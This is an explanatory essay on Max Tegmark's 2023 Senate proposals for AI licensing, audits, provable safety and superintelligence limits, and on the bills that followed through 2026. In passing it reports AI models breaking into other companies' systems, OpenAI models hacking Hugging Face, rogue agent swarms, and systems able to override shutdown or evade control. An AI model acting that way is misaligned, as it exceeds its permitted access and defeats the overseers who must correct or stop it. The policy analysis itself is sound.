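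Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that chips should run only software that comes with a mathematical proof. To produce such software, developers would train a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to do a task. Another AI would then study the network and rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. Tegmark's research group had done this on a tiny scale. They trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a short program from it, and proved that the program would add any two numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen.

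Language models are far more complicated than addition, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the powerful systems people eventually deployed would not be neural networks. So if a licence required a mathematical proof of safety, neither Heron nor ChatGPT could get one. That requirement would have banned the controllable general-purpose AI whose benefits Tegmark had just praised. His plan makes more sense if an ordinary licence requires strong evidence, as FDA approval does.

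The main objection to provable safety is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may not match the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked its software for internal faults, but this could not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software. Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was a notable achievement.

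Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He was mainly interested in protecting infrastructure, such as computers and the chips that AI runs on. Another commenter agreed that a program could come with a proof of its own security, but asked how anyone could prove that its innocent-looking requests would never trigger an unknown bug in another database. Proofs look promising for securing particular systems, but much less so for showing that a general-purpose system will do no harm once it is outside those protections.

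Stuart Russell suggested a narrower requirement at the eighth forum. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he agreed with Tegmark that developers should have to demonstrate safety before release, but admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement. He proposed starting with proofs that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. A system that passed could still be harmful. Defamation would be very hard to rule out by proof because it depends on facts about the person, but an auditor could at least test for all of these behaviors. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 would have failed such a test.

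### Should Congress regulate the technology or its uses?

Ng wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a car or a weapon, and it makes sense to regulate those products but not motors above a certain horsepower. A small AI model can give bad medical advice just as a large one can. Ng would put heavier duties on applications with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do far more harm than a research project with 100.

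Tegmark agreed with Ng about most narrow AI and would have left it to existing regulators. The comparison with a motor works less well for general-purpose models. A motor does nothing until somebody builds a machine around it, while a company can offer the same model to programmers, patients and criminals on the same day. Russell noted that AI systems could already send email, buy things online and hire people. Ng also classed a model still under test in a data centre, with no users, as technology, not an application. The break-ins of 2026 happened at that stage, so his approach would not have covered them.

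His point about size is stronger. *Certified Safe*, which supports a threshold based on computation, concedes that a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Any fixed threshold will therefore let increasingly capable systems through.

### Open models

Stella Biderman, who sat on the same panel as Tegmark, runs EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes language models. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she argued that secrecy was itself a safety problem, because outsiders can properly study a model's reliability and controllability only if they can inspect the model and its training data. She said that companies suspended the accounts of researchers who probed their products, and that safety filters were better at making models look safe than at making them safe. She did not want the public to have to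 rely on company-approved auditors.

Tegmark's own work partly supports her. In his December talk he described what his group had found inside Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. A badly drafted licence that limited "access to" weights as well as their publication could have prevented that research.

Russell thought open release dramatically increased the risks, because criminals get the model too and can easily remove its safeguards. He wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. This seems unlikely to work, because anyone able to remove the safeguards could probably remove the shutdown code as well. A better answer to Biderman would be to give independent researchers full access to the most dangerous models under secure conditions, and to let developers publish the rest. Tegmark's text allows this, because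 the limits on weights depend on what the audit finds, but it does not guarantee researchers access.

### Would licences protect large firms?

Sam Altman of OpenAI had himself asked Congress for an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, and Microsoft's president soon said something similar, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. This made many people suspicious. Ng thought large companies wanted licences to "pull up the ladder" behind them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that if thousands of products relied on a few licensed models, one security flaw could affect them all.

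Licensing would spare start-ups only if the law set a high threshold, and Tegmark wrote just "highly-capable". The usual reply to concerns about start-ups is that only the largest developers would need a licence. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at around $100 million, so a start-up that could afford the training run could also afford an audit. But Tegmark's narrow high-risk category could also include quite small companies. He also did not explain how the new authority would stay independent of the industry, although he and Omohundro had written a month earlier that corporations were getting better at capturing their regulators.

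Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that anyone could enforce licensing for long. Training an image-recognition system of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. As costs fall, too many people can build a given model for any government to monitor them all. They thought licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most, but even that would have been useful to Tegmark, who wanted safety research to catch up with the technology.

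## What became of the proposals after 2023?

In the three years after the forum, members of Congress proposed something close to each of Tegmark's five recommendations. His main request, a mandatory check on powerful AI before release, is still not law. The bills' resemblance to his statement is weak evidence that he influenced them, because many of the same ideas were already circulating in Washington when he wrote it.

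### What was already on the table

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, more than six weeks before the forum. They wanted an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could also audit those companies. Section 230 would not protect the companies from lawsuits over what their AI produced. The framework covers most of Tegmark's first, third and fourth recommendations.

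The Future of Life Institute openly supported the framework. Shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, it and Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI, published a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They urged the forum's hosts and several House members to adopt federal licensing "similar to" the two senators' plan. They suggested the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a model for the new regulator, which was an odd choice because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need the agency's approval before selling them.

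It is hard to say who influenced whom. Tegmark's statement came after FLI's pause letter called for auditing, certification and liability in March, and after Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in May, at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, six days after the forum. It required developers to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, along with how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. This was close to the registration that Tegmark wanted, but developers did not need the government's permission. Officials had spent months on the order, so Tegmark's statement from the previous week can hardly have shaped it. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

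### The Senate AI roadmap

The forums' four hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page document usually called the Senate AI roadmap. It endorsed a specific funding figure, the $32 billion a year for non-defence AI that Schumer had promoted after the October forum, but on most other subjects it recommended only that Senate committees consider the issues further.

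In their roadmap, the hosts acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose systems reaching AGI. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. They wanted developers and deployers to be held liable for harm to consumers, but noted that it was difficult to assign blame when products act with varying degrees of autonomy. They did not recommend licences, a central AI regulator or any limit on superintelligence.

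In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the four senators and welcomed their recognition of the risks from AGI, but he wanted more action "as soon as possible" and said the United States was already far behind Europe. The press release mentioned that he had taken part in the forum but did not claim that he had influenced the result. Such a claim would have been hard to support, because the hosts had heard from well over a hundred people across nine forums and Tegmark was not at the one on AGI and catastrophe.

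### FLI fills in the details

A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) turned the hosts' general suggestions into proposals that a committee could use to draft legislation. The 2023 statement clearly influenced the plan, which repeats some of the statement's wording almost exactly, including the request for a "centralized federal authority responsible for monitoring, evaluating, and regulating" general-purpose AI. The plan also answers several questions Tegmark had left open.

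The plan gives examples of possible thresholds for requiring a licence: 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training, 100 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), or a certain score on a test of capabilities. A model that crossed any one of these would need an independent audit and a licence for distribution.

Using several thresholds makes evasion harder, but these would cover many models. Meta had released a version of Llama 3 that April with only 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer, and had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. FLI said it wanted to spare smaller developers, but the token threshold would probably have burdened them.

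The auditors would work for the government or be accredited by it, and they could prohibit a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. The new authority could start inside the Department of Energy or Commerce and become more independent later, as the federal cybersecurity agency had done within Homeland Security.

The plan proposed two levels of liability. Developers of the most advanced systems would face strict liability, meaning a victim need not show that anyone was careless. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer showed otherwise. A victim could also recover the full amount from any responsible company in the supply chain, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. The patient in the Heron example would therefore have had a much easier case against Larkfield.

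The plan still had a gap, because a licence "for distribution" does not obviously cover a model that a company uses only internally.

FLI worried that leaving the work to committees would cause delay, particularly with an election in November 2024. That worry was justified, as Republicans won the Senate, Schumer lost control of its agenda, and the new administration was much less interested in regulation.

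### From "absolutely certain" to a ban

Tegmark's proposed limit on superintelligence developed separately from the licences. In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter whose signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

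Tegmark had told the Senate in 2023 that nobody should get a licence to develop such systems until "we can be absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient. The later wording is more lenient on safety because it requires only a broad scientific consensus, which is possible even if a few scientists disagree. But it also adds a requirement for public support, so the prohibition would remain if the public did not want a particular superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. Neither text specifies who would decide that its conditions had been met.

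On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, launched a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, whereas FLI had set conditions for lifting its own.

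The bill's definition of superintelligence is also much broader than Tegmark's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban systems as capable as the brightest people, which Tegmark had classed as controllable in 2023 and wanted to license. Read literally, its definition might already cover some models on the market.

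Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules. Unlike the six-month pause in FLI's 2023 letter, this one has no fixed length. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, so it might catch a project like Osprey during training. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command. Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

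In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported a similar bill in Britain. FLI's campaigning may have helped make a ban respectable among politicians, but that is a guess based on timing. In his announcement, Sanders blamed technology companies for building machines that humans cannot control. Tegmark makes the same complaint, but by 2026 many other people were making it too.

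### Testing without licences

Tegmark was still calling for an "FDA for AI" in September 2026. Most of the bills in Congress by then would have required less than the FDA does.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal built their 2023 framework around licences, but the bill they introduced in 2025, S.2938, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Developers who refused to take part could not release their systems. Having to submit to evaluation is a weaker requirement than having to prove that a system is safe. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing Senate leaders for a vote.

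A more powerful group of senators was negotiating in private: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed what Senate aides and others had told Reuters about their draft bill. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

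This is the closest Senate leaders have come to Tegmark's first recommendation. But a developer must get a licence before releasing a model, while the draft would apparently let a model go on sale unless the government stepped in. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. That would have put some of the burden back on the company.

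Senators in the bipartisan talks on AI safety could not agree on who should run the tests, among other things. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

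On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The 45-day minimum is far shorter than the time the FDA takes to review a drug.

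Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Two days later, Warner said he would keep trying.

House members proposed their own versions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 under which large developers would plan for catastrophic risks and let auditors check that they followed the plans, Gizmodo reported. This is much narrower than Tegmark's audit, which would decide whether a system should go on sale at all. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covered a bipartisan bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI capable of catastrophic harm, a power Tegmark had not mentioned. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* proposed federal research grants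 and a programme to assess AI threats, which is close to Tegmark's fifth recommendation.

The sponsors' explanations give little evidence of Tegmark's direct influence. The Homeland Security bill cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms". Solender linked the burst of activity in September to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Tegmark had warned of serious accidents before most of Congress was interested, but the accidents seem to have persuaded people more than his warning did.

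### What FLI asks for now

FLI's requests have changed less than the politics. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from 20 organisations, including FLI. The organisations asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, both of which Tegmark had wanted in 2023. They did not ask for licences, though they called their list a minimum. A joint letter has to suit everyone who signs it, so this omission is poor evidence that FLI had given up on licensing.

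The letter addressed internal use, which Tegmark's statement had left unclear. After the summer's break-ins, the signatories wanted more examination of models before companies deployed them, "both internally and externally".

On 4 December the Future of Life Institute published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before dangerous AI systems are "used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Tegmark proposed the same basic structure to the Senate. The important change is the word "used", which appears to require testing before a company runs a new model even on its own computers.

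The case for the proposal has also changed. In 2023 Tegmark focused on superintelligence, whereas FLI's summary of the Act begins with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. Congress can consider these risks without first deciding whether superintelligence is near. The Act is an advocacy group's proposal and would need a sponsor in Congress to become a bill.

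### The case for lighter rules

Trump and the Republican leaders of the House preferred to rely on the companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary national security assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licences, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed some steps, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to put those steps into law.

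There is a reasonable argument for trying voluntary measures before compulsory ones. Companies can adopt them at once and change them as the technology changes, while Congress had spent three years failing to agree on a law. Legislators could then see which measures worked before making them compulsory. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested starting with rules the industry thought it could operate under, perhaps with certification like that for quality management. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against smothering American innovation. Cruz's concern about concentrating power in one board is also fair, since a regulator that can stop a product can make expensive mistakes or favour particular firms.

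The weakness of a voluntary promise is enforcement. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest stock market launches in history would really put safety ahead of their share price. When a reporter asked Trump why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Even if he was right, their promise does not bind their successors or competitors.

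Anthropic took a position between these two. It drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. That would leave most ordinary harms to other laws, whereas Tegmark's "undue risk" test could block a model over much smaller harms.

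The parties also disagree about preemption. Cruz and the Trump administration want federal law to override state AI laws, which they consider a patchwork that holds America back against China. FLI and its allies want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so that Congress does not replace the laws in California, New York and Illinois with weaker ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes these state laws.

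Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Tegmark's recommendation | Nearest federal measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and licences | Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill; Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Neither is law; talks on the draft stalled in September |
| Cybersecurity standards and registration | Reporting rules in Biden's order; security controls in Warner's bill | Order revoked in January 2025; bill blocked in September 2026 |
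| Central federal authority | AI Safety Board in Warner's bill; Sanders–Casar agency | Warner's bill blocked; Sanders–Casar bill not law |
| Liability for developers | Hawley's planned bill on AI companies' liability | Announced in September 2026; not law |
| Funding for safety research | Sherman's AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | Proposed; not law |
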